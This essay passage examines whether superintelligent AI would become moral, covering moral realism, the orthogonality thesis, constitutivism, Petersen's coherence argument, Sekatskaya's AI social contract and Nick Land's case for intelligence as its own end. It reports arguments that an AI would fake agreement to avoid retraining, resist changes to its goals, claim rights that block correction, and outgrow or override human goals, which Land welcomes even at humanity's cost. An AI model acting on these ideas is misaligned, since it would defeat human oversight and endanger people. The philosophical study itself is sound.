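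The mathematician Olle Häggström has probably done most to separate these premises. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), he treated moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in the standard account of AI goals. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he named the first three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The Tall Order requires that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and that any such agent that has learned it is compelled to act on it. Häggström is sceptical that we live in such a universe, though he remarked that it would be beautifully benign, with laws that allow matter to become intelligent and guarantee that, once intelligent enough, it works for the good.

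### Whether intelligence finds moral truth

Moral realists have reason to expect a superintelligence to discover moral truths, because intelligent agents tend to be less wrong about things in general, and moral facts, if they exist, are among those things. The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* makes this argument. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2023) adds that an AI capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus and know that there can't be married bachelors. Nobody discovers such truths by observing the world, so a mind that can find them should be able to find moral truths too.

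A commenter on that essay compared possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a set of beliefs as coherent and defensible as it could be. Reasoning moves a thinker along a strand towards one of these centres. But if the true moral beliefs look no different from a perfectly coherent set of false ones, which centre the thinker reaches depends on where they started. Bentham's Bulldog answered that reasoning can also let people grasp deep truths they had missed.

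This answer fits mathematics better than ethics. Two mathematicians who disagree about a theorem can go through the proof line by line until one of them concedes. A utilitarian and a Kantian can agree on every fact about a case, find no contradiction in each other's views, and still disagree about what to do. A superintelligence might be able to settle their dispute, but it would presumably start from what humans have written about ethics, which may be a bad starting point if Street is right about where human values came from.

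*Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of the orthogonality chapter in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), notes that Bostrom needs to show only that high intelligence might not bring true moral beliefs. This is much harder to refute than the claim that a superintelligence would never acquire them.

Evidence from humans is mixed. In a summary of his 2024 paper *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. (Werner Heisenberg is the best-known exception.) *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* lists some brilliant people who did terrible things, including Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics and an ardent Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. Neither set of examples is a representative sample. Many of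 the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts, so they hardly needed exceptional insight to see what was wrong with the regime.

### Reflecting on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, looked for a flaw in the argument that AI poses an existential risk. They reconstructed it with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accepted both, but argued that "intelligence" means something different in each.

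Müller and Cannon argued that an AI would need *general* intelligence, the kind people have but more of it, to escape human control. They found the orthogonality thesis plausible for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill in finding means to a given goal. A program that plays superb Go has plenty of instrumental intelligence but isn't dangerous, because it never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the wider situation. They compared this to the difference between a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out his orders, and a general, who may realise that it is better to lose a battle in order to win the war. If an AI can consider the wider situation, they asked, why can't it also consider whether its goal is worth pursuing?

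Müller and Cannon illustrated the point with an imaginary successor to the Go program AlphaGo. They found it arbitrary that people who worry about AI expect this successor to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

Häggström replied that a superintelligent Go player could consider every thought on their list, but considering a thought doesn't mean accepting it. Take the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means Go games won, the claim is false, and the AI will reject it just as it rejects the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means a drop in the balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI can agree that the claim is true without changing its behavior, because it cares about Go.

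In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, a commenter made a similar point with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In suicide chess, the pieces move much as they do in chess, but each player tries to lose them. Someone could know everything about how the pieces move and still not know which of the two games to try to win.

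Häggström also thought that reflection would usually leave a goal unchanged, for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot protects its goal. A paperclip-maximizing AI that asks whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal has to judge "better" by how many paperclips would result. It would switch only in odd circumstances. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy it and every paperclip in sight unless it adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The paperclip maximizer would then rewrite its goal, because it would calculate that switching leads to more paperclips.

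The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like "maximize paperclips until you find a worthier goal", not simply to maximize paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal unrelated to morality, which the realist argument denies.

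Müller and Cannon are right that an AI able to outwit humanity could also reflect on its goals, but their objection succeeds only if such reflection would lead it to drop the bad ones. They considered that an AI might see what is right and not be moved by it, but they treated this as an extra assumption that would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. It is better understood as part of the thesis, which is about goals and does not rule out moral insight.

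### From knowing to wanting

Dung bases his main reply on this point. He grants that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering moral questions and writing ethics papers, but argues that it might still not care what it morally ought to do. If it doesn't care, its existing goals will seldom give it a reason to start.

One version of the realist argument tries to avoid this reply by tying moral learning to learning in general. Dung discusses a proposal by the philosopher Peter Railton, based partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, that a mind may be unable to become properly sensitive to evidence without also becoming sensitive to moral considerations, because the two abilities develop together. An AI that lacked the moral ability would then probably be impaired elsewhere. A highly intelligent but amoral AI would be unlikely but still possible, which is compatible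 with Bostrom's wording of the orthogonality thesis but would undermine much of the worry. Dung replies that, under the thesis, intelligence is independent of final goals, not of moral reasoning, so an AI that had learned to reason well about ethics might still not want to act on its conclusions.

People sometimes revise their final goals after thinking about them, which seems to count against Dung. He suggests that the final goals of humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons himself out of. Hunger strikes are hard to reconcile with this. Alternatively, he suggests, humans and AI systems differ in this respect. Reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at collecting almost any reward, even a pointless one, and some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles picking up points instead of playing as intended. If Turner is right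 that a trained system need not want its reward, its eventual goal is harder to predict, but that is no reason to expect a moral one. Dung leaves open whether the much wider abilities of a superintelligence could also be trained with almost any reward. If they couldn't, intelligence would put some limits on goals.

Moral internalism, the view that judging an act wrong *necessarily* brings some motivation not to do it, seems to connect knowledge to motivation more directly. If it is true, a superintelligence that knows which acts are wrong must have some motivation not to do them. Dung points out that many internalists accept only a weaker view, limited to people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither. Even if it has the motivation, something else may outweigh it.

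Dung then grants strong internalism for the sake of argument and finds that it doesn't help. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists allow that such a man could exist, but deny that he sincerely *judges* that he ought to do things, perhaps because he uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory. Their thesis is about what counts as a moral judgment, not how anyone will behave. Suppose a superintelligence says "killing is wrong" and turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that it wasn't making a genuine moral judgment, which Dung observes "is not comforting".

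A moral realist can insist that a real superintelligence would understand morality fully, and so would make genuine moral judgments and be moved by them. If "good at reasoning" includes being moved by moral reasons, then a superintelligence is moral by definition, and a paperclip maximizer isn't one even if it easily outwits everybody. But people expect AI to become superintelligent because of its success at tasks such as predicting, planning, proving theorems and writing software. Anyone who concludes from that success that the AI will respond properly to moral reasons has inferred goodness from high performance, and the word "reasoning" makes the inference hard to notice.

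### Norms that come with being an agent

Some of Kant's successors have tried to close the gap by arguing that nobody can be an agent without being subject to certain norms. Defenders of this view, called constitutivism, often compare acting to playing a game. Someone who moves chess pieces with no regard for the rules isn't playing chess, so anyone who does play is bound by the rules whether she likes them or not. If acting has rules of the same kind, they bind every agent, including artificial ones.

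Korsgaard defended the best-known version in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). People can step back from their impulses, so they need reasons for acting on them. They find these reasons in their conceptions of who they are, for example as a mother or a doctor. A person could give up any one of these identities, but she needs some, because as a reflective being she can't act without reasons. Korsgaard concluded that anyone who takes herself to have reasons must value her own humanity, meaning her nature as a reflective being. She also argued that reasons are by nature shared between people, so that valuing one's own humanity means valuing everyone else's.

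J. David Velleman defended a weaker version. He held that action aims at making sense to the agent, so people tend to do what they would find intelligible given how they see themselves. He thought this aim favours morality in the long run but doesn't guarantee it.

Even Korsgaard's version may not lead to morality. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who aimed to maximize suffering could be perfectly coherent, and nobody has shown where such a man would contradict himself.

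Enoch attacked the whole approach in 2006. Even if constitutivists are right that some norm binds agents, someone can reply that she is happy to be a "shmagent", a being just like an agent except that it lacks the aim the norm comes from. Constitutivists answer that she can't opt out, because asking why she should be an agent is asking for a reason, and only agents do that. Enoch replied that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to try to win it, just as a prisoner forced to play chess may have no reason to care about checkmate.

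The constitutivists' answer is even weaker when the shmagent is a machine. They were answering a sceptic who asks for reasons, and they thought that asking already concedes the point. A machine might predict and plan without ever asking for reasons. A machine that can make paperclips may also not be an agent in Korsgaard's sense, in which case her argument doesn't apply to it.

### Learning what a paperclip is

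Petersen argued from coherence to ethics in a different way. He noticed that even "maximize paperclips" is too vague to program. It doesn't specify whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts even though it couldn't hold any paper, or whether an ordinary clip still counts if the machine has already turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into more paperclips. Nobody could settle all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

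This raises a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine revises its final goal to meet some standard, the standard was its final goal all along. If it revises the goal without a standard, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that the standard is coherence. The machine can make a vague goal more definite by fitting it together with its beliefs and plans, any of which, including the goal, it may revise. People seem to do something like this when they work out what they really want.

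From there the argument goes as follows:

1. A coherent agent must have goals that fit together over time. Petersen borrows an example from Street about Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on the anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. She seems less like one odd planner than like two people at war.
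2. Software can copy and split itself, so there may be no fact about whether the machine that carries out a plan is the one that made it. What matters is that they share a goal, as members of one "teleological thread".
3. The thread runs backwards too. The machine's designers gave it a purpose, and it must look to that purpose to find out what its own goal is. It will conclude that they wanted *useful* paperclips.
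4. The designers' own goals are connected in the same way with those of other people, and no sharp line separates one thread from the next. The machine therefore has to make everybody's goals cohere, and Petersen thinks that doing so "plausibly just is ethical reasoning".

Petersen's argument in *Machines learning values* (2020) is weak where it moves from successors to predecessors, because an agent that wants its successors to share its goals has no obvious reason to adopt the goals of whatever produced it. Petersen himself gives a good example. Orgasms evolved to be rewarding because they lead to reproduction, but people have found ways to get the reward without reproducing, and knowing the purpose doesn't make them adopt it. Petersen could reply that people already know what they want, whereas his machine is still finding out and its designers' intentions are its best evidence. But evidence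 of what the designers intended matters to the machine only if it is trying to do what they intended.

Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because each of his claims was plausible but it was much less plausible that all of them were true. He also allowed that a machine with a simple goal, such as making as many copies as possible of one exactly specified clip, might have nothing to learn. In 2020 he described his earlier paper as the best comfort he could concoct, and "pretty cold" comfort.

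### What moral truth might require

If a superintelligence finds the moral truth and acts on it, whether this is good for humans depends on what that truth is. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's 2014 book in which hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so the right act is the one that produces the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain. The AI would then have strong reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the AI would convert them too.

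Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, is turned into hedonium to produce pleasure. But as Häggström's discussion shows, designers could choose this compromise only if the AI were not bound to follow the moral truth. If it were, it would presumably turn the Milky Way into hedonium too.

Writers who trust moral truth have mostly accepted this consequence. Bentham's Bulldog holds that if killing us would be objectively good, we should be killed. Müller and Cannon see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it and add that extinction might not involve harming anyone. Dung, on the other side of the debate, agrees that people probably ought not to resist an extinction that was morally good. The position is consistent, but it means the realist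 argument doesn't show that humans will be safe.

Most moral theories that people take seriously give weight to human lives and forbid killing people in nearly all circumstances. That is some reason to think that the moral truth is good for us, though it is a weaker reason because humans devised all of these theories.

Bentham's Bulldog also used a wager much like the one that once persuaded Yudkowsky. It holds that a disaster doesn't matter if moral realism is false. He put the chance that realism is true at 85% and the chance that the wager works at 50%, so the chance that realism is false and the wager fails is 0.15 × 0.5, or 7.5%. Fabulich's 1999 objection applies here too, since most people would mind dying whether or not realism is true.

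### Multiplying the premises

The argument works only if all its premises are true, so their probabilities have to be multiplied. The figures below are purely illustrative, and each assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral truths | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| A superintelligence finds them | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Knowing them moves it decisively | 0.3 | 0.14 |
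| Acting on them is good for humans | 0.7 | 0.10 |

Three of the four numbers are above one half, but their product is only about 10%. The same figures give a chance of about 4% that the AI follows the moral truth and this is bad for humans (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3). Raising the figure for motivation from 0.3 to 0.9 would triple the 10% to about 30%. The 10% is the chance that every premise holds. The chance that a superintelligence will be good could be higher, since its designers might give it good values in some other way.

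Philosophers' opinions offer a rough check. According to Dung, in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% favoured anti-realism. On moral motivation, 41% favoured internalism and 45% favoured externalism, which denies internalism.

We can't tell from these percentages how many hold both views. If the two opinions were unrelated, the share would be 0.65 × 0.41, or about 27%, but it could be anything from about 6%, the least possible overlap, to 41%. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which suggests a figure below 27%. This is also why the table has to use conditional probabilities, since someone who becomes more confident in realism may have to become less confident that moral knowledge motivates. The survey's internalists also include people who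 think that the motivation can be weak, whereas the argument works only if it outweighs competing motivations.

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* concedes in a footnote that a strong externalist can reject its argument. The title is therefore too strong, because moral realism alone doesn't conflict with the orthogonality thesis. A person can consistently believe that cruelty is objectively wrong and that a superintelligence might be cruel.

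Häggström accepted that some uncertainty about the Tall Order should lower a person's estimate of the danger from AI, though not to zero. He also described possibilities between the extremes, which Stuart Armstrong had pointed out to him. An AI can settle on nearly any goal under the orthogonality thesis, but on only one under the Tall Order. AIs might instead drift towards one of a handful of goals as they reflect, depending on where they start. Designers would then have to find out which of these goals are tolerable and start the AI near one of them.

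### Building the motive in

Designers could also try to avoid relying on internalism, the weakest premise in the table. If they gave an AI the final goal of doing whatever is morally right, moral knowledge would motivate it even if such knowledge doesn't motivate every rational agent.

Petersen's 2020 paper uses an example of Bostrom's to discuss a design in which an AI has the goal of realizing the values described in a sealed envelope that it hasn't read. The goal stays the same while the AI's beliefs about what it requires change. Until the AI knows more, it has little incentive to harm people, since doing so would probably violate the values in the envelope. If the envelope contained the instruction "do what is right", the AI would have to investigate ethics.

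Petersen saw a danger in letting an AI revise its view of its own goals. People who can't get something sometimes decide that they didn't want it, which Petersen called "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. An AI might likewise come to favour whichever account of its goals is easiest to satisfy. The designers would also still have to get the AI to care about what is right, which is much the same problem as getting it to care about anything else.

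Oesterheld (2018), in *Moral realism and AI alignment*, argued that even anti-realists should want realists to pursue such research, because it would bypass the philosophical disagreements and help resolve the others. For example, two people who disagree about what "wrong" means can still find out whether a given kind of system changes its goals when it reasons about ethics.

### A contract with the machine

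The most recent version of the argument treats moral truth as one of several routes to safety. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) distinguishes forcing human values on an AI, waiting for it to discover the same values itself, and offering it a contract. She expects force to fail because an AI that faces retraining or deletion for disagreeing with its makers has an incentive to pretend to agree, and because nobody could control a much more intelligent system for ever.

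She gives the AI "a decent chance" of discovering the right values if moral truths are like mathematical ones. But she also stresses that recognising an obligation doesn't force an agent to fulfil it. Free agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, which is why people deserve blame when they do. She nevertheless predicts that a genuine moral agent *will* act on the objective values, whatever its designers want, and adds that it would be obliged to disobey them if they had given it the wrong list of values. But if free agents can knowingly do wrong, her prediction holds only if "genuine moral agent" means one that does what it ought to, which leaves open whether the AI will be one.

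Her other route to shared values is evolutionary. Any social species is likely to develop a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out. AI systems might pick up such rules from human writing and from training, or find them useful in dealing with one another. (Such a rule protects humans only if the AIs count them as part of the group.)

Sekatskaya then asks why an AI that could rewrite itself would keep a moral sense that got in its way. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that makes people stop caring about babies. People who care about babies now would refuse it, even for a reward, and an AI that identified with its moral sense would refuse the equivalent. Her argument is convincing, but by the same reasoning Häggström's paperclip maximizer would protect its goal of making paperclips. The argument explains how an AI might keep its values, whether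 good or bad.

She concludes that shared values won't be stable unless AI systems that qualify as agents also have rights, and proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" in which humans and AIs cooperate because both gain from it. This proposal requires less of the AI than the realist argument does, since the AI needn't discover moral truths or care about them. But mutual advantage gives the AI only an instrumental reason to cooperate, which lasts only while it has something to gain from humans.

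The rights she has in mind include protection of an AI's values from any outside interference it hasn't consented to. If those values turned out to be bad, people could correct them only with the AI's agreement.

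## Nick Land's case that intelligence is its own end, from 2013

The British philosopher Nick Land also expected a superintelligence to abandon the goals people had given it, but he thought it would pursue ever greater intelligence rather than find moral truth. He was in favour of this even if it meant the end of humanity. Land taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and later became a leading writer of neoreaction, a movement hostile to democracy. From 2013 he set out his view of AI in short posts on his blog *Outside in*.

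### Means that grew into ends

Land began with the drives that Omohundro had described, such as surviving, acquiring resources and improving one's own thinking. Omohundro and Bostrom treated these as means to some further goal. In *Against Orthogonality*, Land replied that such drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", so there is no further goal. Combined with his other posts, the argument goes roughly like this:

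1. Nature has produced final values only by exaggerating instrumental ones.
2. So the drives that are useful for almost any goal are the only real purposes.
3. The strongest of them is the drive of intelligence to improve itself, because greater intelligence improves every other means.
4. An agent that limits its intelligence for the sake of some other end will lose to one that doesn't.
5. So no other end has authority over intelligence.

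The blogger Malcolm Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), disagreed with most of this but found line 1 plausible. If nature is all there is, he wrote, then honour, loyalty and justice are adaptations that helped social mammals spread their genes, and people have come to feel that they are ends in themselves.

Line 2 doesn't follow, though. If nature makes final values by exaggerating instrumental ones, then final values exist, and they can be as particular as a love of chess. Land could keep line 2 only by refusing to call those values real. The agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests fits his description well, but it came to value collecting keys, not intelligence.

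Land considered the objection that an AI guided only by these drives would doom humanity, and replied that this expresses a fear but doesn't refute him. He was right about that, but his reply doesn't show that anyone should welcome the outcome.

In *Stupid Monsters*, Land argued that nobody can realistically conceive of a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. He wrote that thinking happens only when something drives it, and that an advanced intelligence works largely on itself. It would therefore examine its goals as well as its means, and would not keep a command installed from outside. As evidence, he pointed out that natural selection had failed to make humans care about spreading their genes, and that Moses's commandments had been hardly more effective.

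Yudkowsky uses the same failure of natural selection as evidence that AI will be hard to align, and it supports his conclusion better than Land's. It shows that a mind may not end up with the goal selection shaped it to pursue, but not which goals it will have instead. People have pursued many different ones, including monastic life and gambling.

Land also confuses needing to think with wanting to think above all else. An accountant may think hard all day to pay her mortgage. Jessica Taylor, an AI theorist who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and reads Land more sympathetically than most of her former colleagues, allows that the drive to think needn't be a final goal, as long as it is strong enough that no other drive can switch it off.

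### Gandhi's other pill

Writers on AI often use a story about Gandhi to explain why an agent would protect its goals. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people, and he refuses it because he doesn't want people to die. In *Will-to-Think*, Land replaced this pill with one that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values, perhaps radically. Only someone who has taken the pill can follow the reasoning behind the changes. Land thought Gandhi's choice depends on whether he trusts anything more than intelligence to tell him what is right.

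A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that Gandhi has other options. He could look for a way to become more intelligent that is less likely to change his values, or first work out what would make a change of values an improvement.

Suppose Gandhi takes the pill and comes to approve of killing. He may have discovered a good reason for it, or the pill may have damaged his sympathy for other people while leaving his reasoning intact. He can't tell beforehand which of these would happen, and afterward he will presumably be confident either way. It's reasonable to trust intelligence to answer a question, but it's less clear why he should trust a pill that may also change which answers he cares about.

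Land also argued that refusing the pill is self-undermining, because anyone who argues for refusing it is relying on thought. But relying on something doesn't commit a person to having as much of it as possible, just as needing to eat doesn't commit anyone to gluttony.

Finally, Land asked who would win, the people who put thinking first or those who put something else above it. He expected the first group to win. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani explained that he was being rude on purpose, because being polite to a position that "immunizes itself against reasons" is a form of complicity. His charge against the position seems fair here, because if the test is who wins, no reason for preferring the losing side can count.

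### Beliefs and values at a slant

Taylor's own view lies between Bostrom's orthogonal view and Land's diagonal one, on which all agents move towards the same goal as they become more intelligent. Taylor holds that the relation between intelligence and goals is *oblique*, meaning that an agent's goals shift as it gets smarter, but not all agents end up with the same goals.

Taylor's reason is that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. An agent can only have goals about things it can represent. She asks how a rabbit would like the stars to be arranged into computers. The rabbit has no view. If it became intelligent enough to have one, it would somehow have to extend its liking for clover and its fear of foxes to a question they don't settle, and there are presumably many ways to do that.

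Even the mathematics of choice doesn't fully separate what an agent believes from what it values. An agent that maximizes expected utility multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value. Suppose one walker thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and puts the harm of getting wet at 10 units, while another puts the chance at 10% and the harm at 50. The expected harm is 5 units for both, so both will carry an umbrella if the nuisance of carrying it is less than 5 units. We can't tell from their choices which walker thinks rain is more likely and which minds getting wet more.

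Taylor also described how a fixed goal could stop controlling the agent that has it. One component of a mind might score possible futures by a simple rule and never change, while the other components keep getting smarter. The other components might then develop drives of their own and learn to work around the scorer, much as people don't always follow the rewards evolution built into them.

If Taylor is right, we should be less confident that a superintelligence would keep the exact goal it had after training. We can't infer from her thesis what it would want instead, and she doesn't think paperclip maximizers are impossible. She expects a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer to agree about most things for millions of years. Both would turn much of the Earth into computers and send probes across the galaxy. They would disagree about what to build in the end, which she calls "luxury consumerism".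 But what gets built in the end is the whole point for either AI, and people living on the Earth in the meantime may have reason to fear both.

### What it costs to keep a simple goal

A writer who posts as lumpenspace, and who had persuaded Taylor to read Land, defended something closer to Land's own position in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026). He separated three claims:

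- Intelligence does not imply human morality.
- Minds with very strange goals are possible.
- We should expect a reflective AI that keeps improving itself to remain bound to a simple goal that emerged in training.

He accepted the first two and argued against the third. He wrote that a paperclip maximizer is possible but not a plausible result of training, self-modification and competition.

Several commenters answered that he was attacking a view nobody holds, since the orthogonality thesis doesn't say that all goals are equally likely. One added that people consider alignment hard largely because goals are difficult to preserve while an AI modifies itself. lumpenspace replied that he was surprised, then, that they set this difficulty aside when the goal was a bad one. This is a good point against anyone who predicts literal paperclips. But a pessimist only has to claim that the AI's later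 goals will also be bad for people, not that any particular goal will last.

Land's positive argument is that a simple goal puts an AI at a disadvantage. An AI that keeps wanting paperclips while it takes over the world has to preserve the concept of a paperclip through every revolution in its understanding of physics. It also has to keep caring about paperclips after learning that it does so by accident, refuse modifications that would make its motives more adaptive, and hold off rivals that pursue general capability directly. Land concludes that a rival without these burdens should eventually win.

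Even a small burden could be decisive in a long contest. Suppose two AIs start out equal, and one doubles its resources every year while the other, slowed by 1%, multiplies them by 1.98. After three years the slower AI has 97% as much as its rival, but after seventy it has about half as much, and after seven hundred less than a thousandth. The burden hardly matters if the contest is short, if the slower AI has a large head start, or if both run out of things to acquire.

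A wish for intelligence is also probably no easier to keep. "Intelligence" seems at least as hard to define as "paperclip", and an AI would have to preserve that concept through the same revolutions. One commenter remarked that there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent, just as there are endlessly many directions in which to do mathematics. An AI that wants more intelligence still has to choose which of those ways to pursue.

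lumpenspace thought it contradictory to imagine an AI reflective enough to conquer its rivals but too oblivious to notice that its goal is a by-product of training. A commenter pointed out the obvious reply, that the AI would notice and not care. People know that evolution gave them their values, and most of them go on caring about the same things. If learning where a goal came from were enough to dissolve it, a drive towards intelligence would dissolve too, since on this account selection put it there.

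The evidence from humans is mixed. lumpenspace observed that an alien looking at the Large Hadron Collider would not guess that its builders had evolved to hoard calories and show off to mates. Simple drives can evidently grow into something much larger in an intelligent creature. But his examples also include people ruining their lives over chess, a narrow goal that intelligence has made more consuming. A commenter added that physics students don't change their taste in art or stop having sex when they learn quantum mechanics, which changes their picture of the world about as much as anything does. Another replied that losing one's faith in God often does change what a person wants. So some changes in worldview alter people's goals and others don't, which fits Taylor's thesis better than Land's.

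### Ants, locusts and a single winner

Selection doesn't always favour intelligence, either. One commenter noted that ants are extremely successful because they suit their surroundings so well. Small programs that can replicate with almost no resources, and copy useful methods from one another, might do even better against a few very clever agents. lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

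Another commenter argued from physics that thinking uses energy, so selection works against any thinking that doesn't gain at least as much as it uses. Intelligence has gained far more than it used so far because it opened up new sources of energy, but those may run out. The eventual winners might then be something like locusts, probes just clever enough to spread across space and consume what they find. Taylor answered that a fleet of simple probes would lose to a civilization that combined them with good strategy, which is plausible as long as there is an opponent to fight.

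lumpenspace's reply was that intelligence means being *able* to think deeply when it helps, not doing so all the time. Detailed models and long deliberation count as signs of it, he wrote, only if they bring an agent closer to a goal. This is sensible, but it gives up a good deal. If the winners think only as much as their goals require, then thinking is a means for them, and they must want something else.

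The objection that lumpenspace took most seriously in his discussion of selection concerns a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single agency that controls everything. An AI with a simple goal doesn't have to survive endless competition if it wins once and then prevents any further competition. He called this "the real crux" and admitted that it could happen. He answered that a singleton can't stop being intelligent after winning, because it has to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully predict. In the comments he compared it to Rome and the British Empire, neither of which escaped selection for long.

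A singleton would need to be intelligent, but that gives it an instrumental reason to think, which a paperclip maximizer also has. Rome was also made up of people who had their own ambitions and who died and left their posts to others. An AI that could copy itself exactly might avoid both problems. With no rival to overtake it, a singleton that was 1% slower would make somewhat fewer paperclips but keep its position.

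lumpenspace listed findings that would count against his view. He would revise it if increasingly capable models kept to their literal training targets through major changes in how they understood the world, or if self-modifying systems protected arbitrary goals without drifting towards a general increase in their options. He would also revise it if agents that optimize for intelligence routinely lost to agents with narrow, rigid goals in complex environments, or if reflection did not unsettle narrow goals in people or machines. He added that if a singleton locked in a simple goal early enough, his view might still be true in the long run but would be much less comforting. Researchers could look for most of these results in small systems now, but none of them would show whether more intelligence is good.

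### A syllogism about alignment

One commenter suspected that lumpenspace was relying on a claim about value as well as a prediction. In the discussion, lumpenspace had called a universe organized around paperclips "valueless", because paperclips are "dead residue", and had said that growing intelligence is the only process we know of that can generate new value. The commenter tried to write out the reasoning behind this, and Taylor reworded it:

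1. For a wide variety of goals, aligning an AI to the goal would prevent it from getting smarter.
2. Goodness comes from getting smarter.
3. So, for a wide variety of goals, aligning an AI to the goal is bad.

The exceptions are the goal of becoming more intelligent and any goal highly compatible with it. Taylor offered this as a reconstruction of Land's argument, and she also noted the main objection to premise 1, that an AI can get smarter as a means to another goal.

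Some arithmetic shows how far this goes. Suppose a paperclip maximizer has ten years. In each year it can either study, which doubles its capacity, or make paperclips at its current capacity, which starts at one crate a year. If it studies for k years and then works, it makes 2<sup>k</sup> × (10 − k) crates. The most it can make is 512, and it does so by studying for eight years or for nine. With a thousand years, it would study for 998 or 999 of them. So its goal stops it from getting smarter only at the very end. (If studying became less and less useful it would stop earlier, but it would also be giving up less.)

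Premise 1 would be stronger if a mind could keep some goals only by failing to understand something about them. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* compares an AI that wants paperclips for their own sake with a superintelligence that makes them because somebody pays it to. If the first AI could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to realise how pointless they are, it would be less intelligent than the paid one, and a strong version of the orthogonality thesis would be false. Nobody in the exchange showed that any goal requires such a failure. Calling paperclips pointless also presupposes a standard, and by the AI's own standard they are worth making.

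Taylor noted that nearly everyone agrees aligning AI would mean developing it more slowly in the near term. This supports a version of premise 1, but it describes a delay, and whether a delay is bad depends on how people use it.

Premise 2 can mean that good things, such as medicine and music, have often *resulted* from greater intelligence, or that their goodness *consists* in greater intelligence. History supports the first claim. But pearls result from irritated oysters, and a jeweller who values pearls has no reason to value irritation for its own sake. The syllogism requires at least that any loss of intelligence makes things worse overall, which is much harder to believe.

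The commenter asked Taylor whether she could imagine a being that she would value less as it got smarter, even if it kept getting smarter forever. Taylor suggested an AI that tortures people, and another that kills every alien species to slow the universe down. She also wanted to know how realistic such cases are, and said she was claiming only that intelligence is good other things being equal. On that reading, the conclusion also holds only other things being equal. Aligning an AI to a goal has a drawback if it makes the AI less intelligent, but it may still be well worth doing if the goal is to avoid torturing anyone.

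### The source of a value and what has value

Land's own account of how value arises is much grimmer than this talk of getting smarter suggests. In *Hell-Baked*, he wrote that "everything of value has been built in Hell". He meant that everything complex or admirable in living things exists because, over immense periods, selection killed off nearly all the alternatives. He also thought that whatever people shelter from selection degenerates. His case therefore combines three claims:

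- *Empirical.* Selection favours drives towards greater intelligence.
- *Historical.* Our values came from that process.
- *Evaluative.* More of the process is good.

Suppose the empirical and historical claims are both true, so that compassion, for example, exists because compassionate animals outbred others, and many creatures starved along the way. A person who values compassion has good reason to be sorry that they starved. She can consistently be glad that compassion exists, wish it had come about differently, and hope that the process that produced it will now stop.

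As Huxley pointed out, evolution produced our immoral sentiments as well as our moral ones, and we need a standard from outside evolutionary history to weigh them against each other. A process that once produced something may also stop producing it. If the locusts win, the selection that gave rise to minds will have eliminated most of them, and anyone who thinks selection is good in itself will have to approve. Some effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, might accept this.

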